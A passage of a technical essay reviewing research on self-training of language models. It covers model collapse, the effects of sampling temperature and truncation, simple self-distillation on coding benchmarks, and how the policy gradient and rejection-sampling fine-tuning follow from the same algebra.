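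Their test used StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model. In each of three generations, the model continued 4,200 passages, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. With the same seed every time, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. With a new shared seed in each generation, it ended at 0.95, and with a separate seed for every text, it stayed above 0.99.

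Sharing the random draws leaves the first average update at zero, but it makes thousands of texts behave more like a few independent samples. Replaying the draws does more damage because the parameters then depend on the same random numbers that will choose the next samples, so the tokens chosen before are chosen again by a larger margin. In the four chains the researchers followed most closely, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of the texts.

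The seed therefore explains the fast loss of variety in these runs, but removing it did not make self-training harmless. With independent seeds, five of eight models drifted slowly, and their texts became somewhat harder for another model to predict. The other three became incoherent within three generations, though their variety scores stayed high. These runs also used top-p sampling and repetition penalties, so they do not show the effect of drift alone.

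### A billion self-written tokens at a time

The largest direct test of plain self-training is *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026). It used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote one billion tokens and the researchers trained it further on them. The model started each text from nothing, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage in its original training data.

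They measured the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original training corpus. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss per token, so lower is better. The models started at the values in the first and fourth rows:

| Model and prefix | Average score, start → round 3 | Perplexity, start → round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prefix | 59.9 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.84 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.99 |
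| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 12.01 |
| 13B, no prefix | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 10.07 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.12 |

All six versions got worse on both measures, but the declines were small, between 0.9 and 2.2 points on the benchmarks.

The researchers also tried filtering three billion tokens generated by the 7B model, keeping only the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity under that same model. After one round, the versions trained on these thirds scored 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without filtering and 59.9 for the starting model. Filtering by the model's own probabilities may have prevented a little damage, but it did not improve the model.

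Finally, they ran a control with the same training settings on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second training stage. Real text lowered the 7B model's perplexity from 11.43 to 11.10 and raised its average score by 0.7 points, while self-written text raised its perplexity to 11.75. For the 13B model, real text lowered perplexity from 10.50 to 10.06 and left the average score unchanged, while self-written text raised perplexity to 10.60 and lowered the average score by 0.8 points.

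The paper does not state the sampling temperature or whether the researchers truncated the distribution, so there are at least three possible causes of the decline: drift, altered sampling and the learning-rate schedule.

The schedule is unlikely to be the complete explanation, because in the control the same schedule did no overall harm with real text. It could still contribute, since every step adds noise and the noise grows with the learning rate. A model trained on real text also learns something that can outweigh the noise, while a model trained on its own text does not. If the schedule contributes in this way, it does so by setting the amount of drift, so the schedule and drift are not separate explanations.

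Either drift or altered sampling could explain the pattern. Random drift should make a model near its minimum loss slightly worse each round, and the log loss of the 7B model without a prefix rose by 0.027, 0.027 and 0.016 in the three rounds. Altered sampling is also plausible because many generation programs truncate the sampling distribution by default. The variety of the generated texts fell over the rounds in most settings, as expected under either explanation. In the runs by Sumit and colleagues described earlier, top-p sampling with two passes lowered the entropy sharply, while near-ancestral sampling left it flat.

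A better experiment would use ancestral sampling and vary the batch size while keeping the number of steps fixed. Larger batches should reduce drift but not a shift caused by altered sampling. Until someone does this with a model of comparable size, the cause will remain uncertain.

The perplexity figures also need some caution. The starting 13B model has a perplexity of 9.61 in the main results and 10.50 in the control, a larger gap than any effect of training. In the main results, its first round without a prefix lowered perplexity to 9.32, but in the control the same setting raised it. The steady fall in benchmark scores is probably more reliable.

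Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that reported successes are due more to human-designed pipelines. The zero-average result predicts the lack of any gain, but they did not establish what caused the losses, so their evidence doesn't show that collapse is inherent. In contrast, *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* finds that base models can improve by training on unprompted text sampled from themselves, provided that the text suits the model being trained. If that result holds up, exact sampling with equal weights can't explain the gain, which would have to come from chance, from some change to the sampling or weighting, or from an optimiser that turns zero-mean noise into a preferred direction.

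### Model collapse, and why keeping human text prevents it

The best-known claim about self-written training data is that it ruins models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this effect "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give a critical account of that work in *Position*. In the original work's mathematical example, one repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The fitted width shrinks towards zero while the centre wanders away at random. This is the same drift as in the example with three answers, but with a continuous quantity.

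The preprint's language experiment used OPT-125M, a very small model, first trained on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Perplexity on real text rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations also wrote some text that the original model would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, and the model had collapsed under only some of them.

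Their main objection is that many of the alarming results assume developers discard all earlier data in each round and train only on the newest model's output. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, including Schaeffer, replied to Shumailov that collapse does not occur if developers keep the human text and add each round's model-written text to it.

Riis's variance formula shows why. Start with ten human answers, and add ten model-written ones in each round without deleting any. In round $k$ the newest batch makes up $1/k$ of the data, so it adds a variance of at most $p(1-p)/10k^2$. The total, counting the original ten answers as the first round, can't exceed

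$$\frac{p(1-p)}{10}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right) = \frac{p(1-p)}{10}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.64, the standard deviation of A's probability never rises above 0.20, compared with 0.16 for a model fitted to the human answers alone. If each batch replaces the last, the standard deviation climbs to 0.5. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites later theoretical work that claims the same bound holds far more generally.

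In the example, the first estimate, which uses only the human answers, is the most accurate, and every model-written batch adds noise to it. Keeping the human text limits the harm from self-written text, but it gives no reason to expect the model to improve.

Developers often can't train on all the data they have accumulated. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reports that Joshua Kazdan and colleagues found slow degradation when each generation was trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Liu and Han examined the data the group released for one of its models. In one iteration, three quarters of the texts occurred between 54 and 60 times each, about what a shared seed would produce in batches of 64. Liu and Han do not claim to know how much this repetition affected the results.

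New human text in each round helps more than old text does, and Gilestro worked out how much is needed. When human samples are a small minority, $m$ of them per round preserve a share of about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the original diversity. One sample preserves two thirds and ten preserve 95%, regardless of how many model-written samples there are. Preserving rare items takes many more human samples. A developer needs ten thousand per round to have a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-ten-thousand item in each round. These samples are an outside signal, so a model that keeps its variety this way is not training on its own text alone.

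Other recent work studies setups that are further from a closed loop. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one large round of training on rephrased text caused no visible degradation, while textbook-style synthetic text did show signs of collapse. Rephrasing starts from existing text, which may explain some of the difference. Vu and colleagues studied models that train on one another's output, so each model is an outside source for the others. These models can learn concepts missing from their own data, but they also become more alike.

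### Which parts of the language disappear

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) found a more systematic pattern than random drift alone would produce. Under drift alone, rare features of a language would be the most likely to vanish, and a feature's average frequency over many runs would not change. Liu trained each of five small models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, on its own output for ten rounds, with 3,000 texts per round.

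In GPT-2, the smallest model, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Some common measures of complexity, such as word length and depth of sentence structure, went up, so the text looked more sophisticated while its range of constructions shrank.

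Liu ranked 17 features by how many nested grammatical relations each requires. Across the five models, this ranking predicted the rate of decline better than rarity did (correlations of 0.54 and 0.23). When GPT-2 went through the same number of rounds on fresh human text, the correlation was close to zero (0.04), so continued training alone probably did not cause the pattern.

Some of the details are less convincing. Liu counts irregular past tenses as structurally deeper than regular ones, which is debatable. The 32 prompts were all statements, which made questions less likely from the start. Results also varied a lot between runs. After six generations, the correlation was 0.42 in the main GPT-2 run but between 0.09 and 0.18 in three repeat runs.

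More importantly, the main experiments did not use ancestral sampling. Liu set the temperature to 0.9, applied both top-k and top-p truncation, and penalised repeated words. Any of these can push the model in a consistent direction. Liu also ran five generations with ancestral sampling. Connecting words, hedges and other surface features, which had risen in the main experiments, now fell by about 11% on average, which suggests that the altered sampling caused the earlier rise. Features that need an embedded clause or similar structure still declined, by 26.5%. Exact drift predicts no average decline, so chance or the optimiser may have contributed.

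## Changing how the samples are drawn: temperature and truncation

Most researchers who train a model on its own text, including Liu, change the sampling temperature, forbid unlikely tokens, or do both. This departs from ancestral sampling, so the average update is no longer zero. Nearly the same algebra gives its direction.

### Where the average update points

Suppose the samples come from a distribution $q$, while the model gives probabilities $p_\theta$. The expected log loss on the samples is $H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$. Only the second part depends on the parameters, so the average score is

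$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = -\nabla_\theta D(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

Training therefore pulls the model towards $q$. On the logits this pull is easy to calculate. A sampled answer $y$ pushes the logit of answer $j$ by $\mathbf{1}[y=j]-p_j$. The first part averages $q_j$ when $y$ comes from $q$, so the average push is $q_j - p_j$. For the three-answer model, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

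| Sampling rule | Target $q$ for A, B, C | Average push on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.158, −0.063, −0.095 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | −0.085, 0.022, 0.063 |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.125, 0.075, −0.200 |

The same rule applies at every token of a longer text, with the next-token probabilities after the prefix in place of $p$ and $q$. Changing how samples are drawn also changes which prefixes come up.

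None of these changes depends on which answer is correct. A slightly lower temperature raises an answer's probability exactly when its surprisal, $-\log p$, is below the model's entropy. The entropy here is 1.03, and the surprisals of A, B and C are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. Slight cooling therefore raises the probability of A and lowers those of B and C, which helps only if A is correct. In the large set of calibrated problems from the first section, the model's first choice is correct half the time. Fitting the targets in the table would change sampled accuracy on that set from 38% to 42.1% for temperature 0.5, 35.7% for temperature 2 and 42.5% for top-2 truncation.

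### Repeated rounds, and what decoding can already do

If each round of training fits its target exactly and the new model writes the next round's samples, the exponents multiply. After $k$ rounds at temperature $T$,

$$p_k(y) \propto p_0(y)^{(1/T)^k}.$$

At $T = 0.5$, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 over three rounds. At $T = 2$, the three outcomes have probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 after three rounds. Byrnes's guess was right for exact fits. The model tends to certainty at temperatures below 1 (barring ties for first place) and to a uniform distribution above 1. The effect of mild settings accumulates, so seven rounds at 0.9 sharpen the model slightly more than one round at 0.5.

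The commenter who objected to calling this mode collapse was right too, at least in exact arithmetic, because after three rounds at temperature 0.5, sampling the final model at temperature 8 recovers the original distribution. Truncation can't be undone this way, because no temperature brings back a token whose probability is zero. With k = 2, top-k truncation removes answers only in the first round, since the two most likely answers stay the two most likely. Top-p truncation can keep removing answers in later rounds. With a threshold of 0.6, the three-answer model loses C in the first round, which raises A's probability to 0.625. A then exceeds the threshold alone, so the second round removes B.

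Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Model Can Help Itself* that a model which exactly fits samples drawn at temperature $T$ is the original model with its logits divided by $T$. Sampling from the original model at temperature $T$ would therefore give the same outputs without any training. To show that training added something, a researcher has to show that the trained model beats the original at the original's best temperature, which may be far from its default.

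### Sharpening tokens is different from sharpening texts

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it can have the opposite effect to sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model's first token is a with probability 0.6 or b with probability 0.4. After a, ten continuations are equally likely. After b, only one is possible. The most likely first token is a, but the most likely text starts with b, because that text has probability 0.4 and each of the ten others has 0.06.

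At $T=0.5$ the token rule squares the first-token probabilities and rescales them:

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2} = 0.69,$$

so a becomes more likely. The ten continuations stay equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of the eleven whole texts gives b instead a probability of

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 10\times 0.06^2} = 0.82.$$

The whole-text rule lowers the probability of a because that probability is split among many continuations, whereas the token rule doesn't take those continuations into account. A second round widens the difference, raising a to 0.84 under the token rule and b to 0.995 under the whole-text rule.

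Neither rule is better in general. If the ten continuations are ten phrasings of one correct answer, the whole-text rule leads the model away from that answer because it can be written in many ways. If they are ten different guesses, b may well be the safer choice. But because the two rules can favour different answers, a theorem about a model that sharpens towards its most probable texts doesn't automatically apply to a model trained on low-temperature samples, which sharpens towards its most probable next tokens.

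### Simple self-distillation

The best-known positive result from altered sampling comes from simple self-distillation, a method that Zhang and colleagues at Apple published in April 2026. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, using a chosen temperature and truncation. They discarded empty answers and one-line stubs but did not run the code or check the answers. Then they fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions with the ordinary log loss.

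For their main model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct from Alibaba, they sampled the training solutions at temperature 1.6, with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.8. Training took 2,500 steps of 32 examples each, or about eight passes over the data (more, if the software packed several solutions into one example). They sampled the trained model at temperature 0.9, again with truncation.

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems published between February and May 2025, with ten answers per problem. Pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%. On the hard problems, pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. These gains don't look like simple sharpening, which usually hurts pass@5 relative to pass@1.

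All six models tested improved. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 7.5 points, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 3.5, and two Qwen models that write long reasoning before answering gained 3.3 and 2.1. The reported gain of 5.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B can't be right as printed. Its score rose 3.3 points on easy problems, fell 0.8 on medium ones and rose 1.7 on hard ones, and no average of those changes reaches 5.3. With the mix of difficulties implied by the other models' scores, the gain would be about 1.3.

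Zhang and colleagues also compared the trained models with the untrained ones sampled at different temperatures, a comparison the exact-fit argument makes necessary. They sampled the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct at many temperatures, keeping its recommended truncation, and pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model scored 11.8 points above the best of these. The other three Qwen models kept a lead of 1.1 to 5.8 points after training. So training changed Qwen3-30B-Instruct in some way that a different temperature did not reproduce.

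### Forks and locks

They distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, such as after `if n ==`, usually only one value makes sense, although many wrong tokens each keep a little probability. At a fork, such as the start of a function body, a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure might all lead to working solutions. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but makes the model choose the same approach each time it reaches a given fork. A high temperature lets the model explore different approaches at forks but causes more errors at locks. Even rare errors matter because a program has many locks. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, only 37% of programs will avoid one.

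Truncation affects locks and forks differently without anyone having to label them. At a lock, one or two tokens are enough to reach the top-p threshold, and truncation removes the rest. At a fork, several tokens remain, and a temperature above 1 makes their probabilities more even.

One can see both effects in the loss. Let $S$ be the set of tokens that survive truncation at some position, $q$ the distribution from which the program samples there, and $K_\theta$ the total probability that the model in training gives to $S$. Write $p_\theta(\cdot\mid S)$ for that model's distribution rescaled to $S$, and $p_{\theta,T}(\cdot\mid S)$ for the same distribution at temperature $T$. The expected loss then splits into

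$$-\log K_\theta \;+\; (1-T)\,H_{1/T}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid S)\big) \;+\; T\,D\big(q\,\|\,p_{\theta,T}(\cdot\mid S)\big) \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

$H_{1/T}$ is a Rényi entropy, a measure of spread defined by $H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_v p_v^\alpha$. The first term falls as probability moves into the surviving set. In the second, the factor $1-T$ is negative when the temperature is above 1, so spreading probability more evenly within the set lowers the loss. Below 1, concentrating it lowers the loss, and at exactly 1 the term vanishes. The third term ties the model to the original model's relative weighting of the surviving tokens.

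In the three-answer model with temperature 2 and top-2 truncation, the first term changes the logits by (0.125, 0.075, −0.200), which moves probability from C to A and B. The second changes them by (−0.061, 0.061, 0), which moves A and B closer together. The third contributes nothing to the first step, because training starts from the original model. The sum is (0.064, 0.136, −0.200), so B gains more than A, and both gain at C's expense.

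The sampling program used in these experiments applies the temperature before it truncates, so a higher temperature lets more tokens through a fixed top-p threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the three-answer model keeps only A and B at temperature 1 but keeps all three answers at temperature 2. This is why raising the temperature of an untrained model to help at forks also lets unlikely tokens back in at locks.

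To illustrate the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues built a small simulation in which a successful path passes through a starting choice, one fork and three locks. The correct token at each lock initially has a probability of 75%. With top-p at 0.8 and the best temperature, 0.64, the original model succeeds 8.3% of the time. One exact round of training on samples drawn at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.85 raises the probability of the correct token at each lock to 94.8%. The best temperature is then 2.09, at which the model succeeds 13.8% of the time.

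This simulation supports the account of forks and locks, but it doesn't show that training is necessary. Its trained model is exactly the original distribution after one pass of temperature and truncation. A sampling program could apply that pass itself, followed by the second temperature and truncation, and also succeed 13.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues discuss truncating before changing the temperature and object that the surviving set would still come from the original model's probabilities. But in the exact-fit case, the trained model's surviving set comes from those same probabilities. Their sweep on the real model varied the temperature within the usual order of operations, so it didn't test this two-stage sampler. Some of the 11.8-point advantage might be available without training.

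Measurements on the real model fit this explanation. After training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct put more of its probability on its top few tokens. At a higher temperature, more tokens remained after truncation than in the original model, and probability was spread more evenly among them.

### Training on gibberish

To test whether the model improved by learning from the many correct solutions among its samples, Zhang and colleagues sampled the training solutions at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and even outputs that began well often turned into a mixture of languages halfway through. The final training loss was 11.29. If that is a per-token figure, it is close to the 11.9 expected for tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 150,000.

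The model still improved, to 48.1% pass@1 and 64.0% pass@5. Learning from correct programs can hardly be the main reason.

However, the 48.1% is the best score from 100 combinations of checkpoint and sampling temperature, all of which the researchers tested on LiveCodeBench v6 itself. They therefore used an outside signal, the benchmark's labelled results, to choose which model and setting to report. Of the 100 combinations, 62 beat the original 42.4%, and the good ones were clustered late in training and at moderate temperatures, so the improvement was probably real, though smaller than the best score suggests.

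The result is also a problem for the explanation. Without truncation in training, only temperature changes the distribution the model is trained to match. A model that exactly fit samples drawn at temperature 2 and was then sampled at 0.9 would be equivalent to the original model sampled at 1.8, and truncating the final samples would affect both equally. Training on the gibberish should therefore have helped no more than raising the original model's temperature, yet the original model never scored above 43.5% in the temperature sweep. The two models were sampled with slightly different truncation (top-p of 0.95 for the trained model and 0.8 for the original), which might account for part of the gap. The rest of the gain came from differences between the trained model and an exact fit.

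### What happens at temperature 1 without truncation

Running the whole procedure with ancestral sampling would test the explanation better. The sampling rule itself would not systematically change the model, so any gain would have to come from something else.

Zhang and colleagues tested five training temperatures from 0.5 to 2, including 1, all without truncation, but they do not discuss the results at temperature 1 separately. They report that the product of the training temperature and the later sampling temperature accounted for about 75% of the variance in performance, which peaked when the product was near 1.2. If the model fit its training samples exactly, performance would depend on this product, but the untrained model sampled at 1.2 would also do as well as the best trained one. The pattern therefore supports the claim that the two temperatures multiply, but does not show that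 training helps.

Li and colleagues give numbers for a temperature-1 run. Their method alternates between sampling answers to mathematics questions and training on them, with one answer per question and no filtering. The updated model writes each new batch, so the samples are never more than one update old. Their main measure averages pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 over six mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the results were:

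| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, sampled at temperature 1 | 38.2 |
| Untrained, sampled at its best temperature | 43.7 |
| Trained on samples at temperature 1 | 44.6 |
| Trained on samples that start at 0.6 and warm to 1 | 55.0 |

The temperature-1 run gained 6.4 points, even though the score-function identity predicts an average update of zero. Part of the gain may come from checkpoint selection, since Li and colleagues report their main method at its best-scoring checkpoint and may have done the same for this run. But three repeats of the main method with the data in different orders had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so I doubt selection explains the whole gain.

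The run also departed from the exact conditions by using a form of Adam, averaging the loss over tokens, and taking a second step on each batch after the first had changed the model. The untrained model scores 5.5 points lower when sampled at temperature 1 than at its best temperature, so even slight accidental sharpening would raise its score.

The main method's gain over the untrained model at temperature 1 was 16.8 points, and 10.4 of those points appeared only with the lower sampling temperature.

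*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a second run at temperature 1, using simple self-distillation as a control for a method that trains a model on its written explanations of past attempts. Qwen3.5-4B made two attempts at each of 767 software repair tasks, at temperature 1 and without truncation (top-p 1), and was then trained on all the attempts, successful or not. After training, it solved 47.0% of the 500 real repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. The explanation method reached 49.2%, and GRPO, with rewards from test results, reached 48.0%.

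So the control, which in theory should have no effect, achieved more than half the gain of the headline method. But the difference is only 14 tasks out of 500. Its standard error would be about 3 points if the two scores were independent, and is smaller in practice because the tasks are the same. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation.

The control also differed from pure ancestral sampling from the current model. The original model wrote every attempt before training began, and at 256 attempts per update, they last only six updates without repetition. The surrounding software also supplied the tokens that mark the end of each turn. When a turn had hit its length limit, training on that token would teach the model to stop where it had not generated an end token itself.

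These results and the flat entropy that Sumit and colleagues measured in their near-ideal run don't contradict the theorem, but they limit its practical use. In a real training run, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation doesn't guarantee an unchanged score. Measuring how much of a gain came from altered sampling therefore requires a control run at those settings, with everything else held fixed.

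### Replications and failures

Li and colleagues' main results come closest to replicating the Apple group's in another subject, although Li and colleagues lowered the temperature and the Apple group mostly raised it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 rose from 22.7% for the untrained model at its best temperature to 39.5%, and pass@32 rose from 61.0% to 67.9%. Despite this difference in temperature, both approaches make stray errors rarer, because lowering the temperature shrinks the tail of unlikely tokens and truncation removes it.

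Of the nine models that Li and colleagues tried, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved on the average score, by 11.4 and 6.7 points. The other seven changed by between −1.2 and +1.5, with confidence intervals that include zero. GRPO, which had an answer key, did better than self-training on all three models where Li and colleagues compared the two on the main question set.

They also looked for evidence that training did more than rescale the temperature. Training changed the most likely token at 7 of 240 fixed prefixes. Changing the temperature can't do that, because it preserves the ranking of tokens. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because random drift would also swap tokens that are nearly tied.

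A second experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained two fresh copies of the original model, one on samples from the original and the other on samples from the self-trained model, all drawn at temperature 0.3. The first copy scored 50.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the second scored 67.1%. The self-trained model had therefore become a better source of training text than the original sampled at the same low temperature. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because a network shares its parameters between contexts, so sharpening one prediction changes others. Accuracy rises if these changes happen to favour correct answers and falls if they favour errors, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it will rise.

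Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, report a failure on the same kind of problem the Apple group used. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered answers to programming questions, sampled at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. Its scores fell below their starting values of 45.1% on LiveCodeBench v5 and 37.5% on v6, even though they chose checkpoints by accuracy on separate labelled problems. The model improved only when it first filtered its own answers.

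The account of forks and locks may explain this. At temperature 0.8 the training samples are less varied at forks, and a truncation threshold of 0.95 removes less of the tail at locks than a threshold of 0.8. But Zhang and colleagues also used temperature 0.8 for Llama, with stronger truncation, and Llama gained 3.5 points. The difference could be due to the weaker truncation or to the different model and training recipe. No experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

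### What the prompts and settings contributed

The choice of prompts doesn't affect the average update from unaltered samples, but it determines where the model gets sharper when the sampling is altered. Training the three-answer model on samples drawn at a lower temperature raises its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.66 on problems where A is correct, but lowers it from 0.30 to 0.24 on problems where B is correct. Choosing problems that the model usually gets right would therefore bring in outside information about the correct answers.

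Zhang and colleagues did not select problems in this way, but their training prompts closely matched the test. Both were competitive programming problems, and the prompts for models like Llama and Qwen3-30B-Instruct specified a Python solution in a code block. Some of the improvement may be adaptation to this task and format. Llama's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, largely because it had started answering with code instead of a number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the same competition and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands. The two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models stayed within about two points on most such tests, so such adaptation is less of a concern for the headline result. Training on unrelated prompts would show how much the match contributed.

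Light and colleagues did use test results to choose prompts. They kept only the tasks on which the model both succeeded and failed in three attempts. They did this to help GRPO, which needs a mixture of successes and failures, but the self-distillation control trained on the same 767 tasks. The control's 2.8-point gain, if real, therefore does not clearly show improvement without an outside signal.

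The sampling settings are a more likely source of outside information in the Apple results. Across the six models, the training temperature ranged from 0.8 to 1.6 and the later sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.1. The researchers searched over such settings on LiveCodeBench v6, the same benchmark they used for the headline result of 55.3%. If that search guided the final choice of settings, labelled test results helped produce that score.

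LiveCodeBench v5, with 374 older problems, gives a partial check on whether tuning to v6 inflated the gains. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points on v5 and 12.9 on v6. If GPT-OSS-20B's gain on v6 was really about 1.3 points, three of the six models gained less on v5 than on v6 and three gained more, so tuning may have inflated some of the scores but is unlikely to have created the whole effect. Li and colleagues likewise started two of their models at temperature 0.6 and the other seven at 0.9, and picked checkpoints by benchmark score. In one of their MATH-500 comparisons, the self-trained model reached 65.0%, while a copy trained on fresh samples from the frozen original reached 40.7% with the same temperature schedule and number of updates. The MATH-500 comparisons used fixed stopping points, so picking the best checkpoint can't explain that difference.

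## Weighting samples by a reward from outside

Plain training on a model's own samples has the same effect on the toy model whether A or B is correct. A developer can make the update depend on the correct answer by multiplying each text's score by a reward, such as 1 for a correct text and 0 for an incorrect one, before averaging. Most reinforcement learning of language models works this way, and its main formula comes from the same algebra that shows the unweighted scores average to zero.

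### The policy gradient

Write $r(y)$ for the reward of a text $y$. The model's expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. The reward of a given text does not depend on the parameters, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, credit the derivation to Ronald Williams, who published it in 1992 with the REINFORCE algorithm. The program never has to differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from an answer key, unit tests or a person.

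For a softmax, the average push on the logit of answer $j$ is $p_j(r_j - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. If B is correct, the toy model's mean reward is 0.3 and the push is (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06). If A is correct, the push is (0.25, −0.15, −0.10).

If every text gets the same reward $b$, the average is $b$ times the average score, which is zero. Plain self-training is the case $b = 1$. (A random reward that ignores the text also averages zero, unless the training algorithm itself favours some texts.) Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged:

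$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta J.$$

The constant is called a baseline, and $r(y) - b$ is the advantage.

A baseline changes the noise in the update. When B is correct, the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the three logits, is 0.164 without a baseline and 0.079 with a baseline of 0.3. Adding 10 to every reward without a baseline would raise the variance to about 67, because each step would then include ten times the plain self-training update, which contributes only noise. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces noise by subtracting the average score of all the samples, which is the plain self-training update.

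### Keeping only the correct answers

A developer can also discard the wrong answers and fine-tune on the rest with the ordinary log loss. Let $c$ be the pass rate, the total probability that the model gives to correct answers on one problem. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \log c = \frac{\nabla_\theta c}{c} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\,\big|\,y\ \text{correct}\big].$$

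A step on the accepted answers therefore follows, on average, the gradient of the log of the pass rate. If B is correct, only Bs pass the filter, and the average push is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), which is the policy gradient divided by the pass rate of 0.3.

On a single problem, then, filtering and the policy gradient point the same way. Across many problems, the division by $c$ gives hard ones more weight. Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms differ mainly in this weighting. In the idealised case of very large groups, GRPO divides by $\sqrt{c(1-c)}$. With only $N$ samples per problem, a filter often finds no correct answer to a hard problem, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that its average weight is then $(1-(1-c)^N)/c$. For three pass rates, the weights on $\nabla_\theta c$ are:

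| Method | $c=0.01$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Filtering, 8 samples per problem | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Filtering, unlimited samples | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |

These figures for filtering apply when every problem with an accepted answer counts equally. If the developer instead pools all accepted answers, easy problems supply more of them, and the update follows the log of the pass rate over the whole set.

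Filtering was used to train language models before GRPO. In STaR (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer, and trained on it. ReST and rejection-sampling fine-tuning for mathematics followed in 2023. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes such methods as a form of expectation–maximisation, an older statistical procedure that alternates between filling in missing data (here, the reasoning) and refitting the model. These methods usually take many training steps on samples from a frozen model, so the identity applies only to the first step. A model that fitted the accepted samples exactly would match the original model restricted to its correct answers.

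Fine-tuning on solutions that someone else wrote also fits this algebra. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write it as a policy gradient in which the reference solution has a reward of 1, divided by the model's probability of writing that solution. They argue that this division makes training unstable, and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with their method. This doesn't contradict the case for weighting by the inverse pass rate, because a problem can have a pass rate of 10% even when the probability of any one long solution is extremely small.

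### What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

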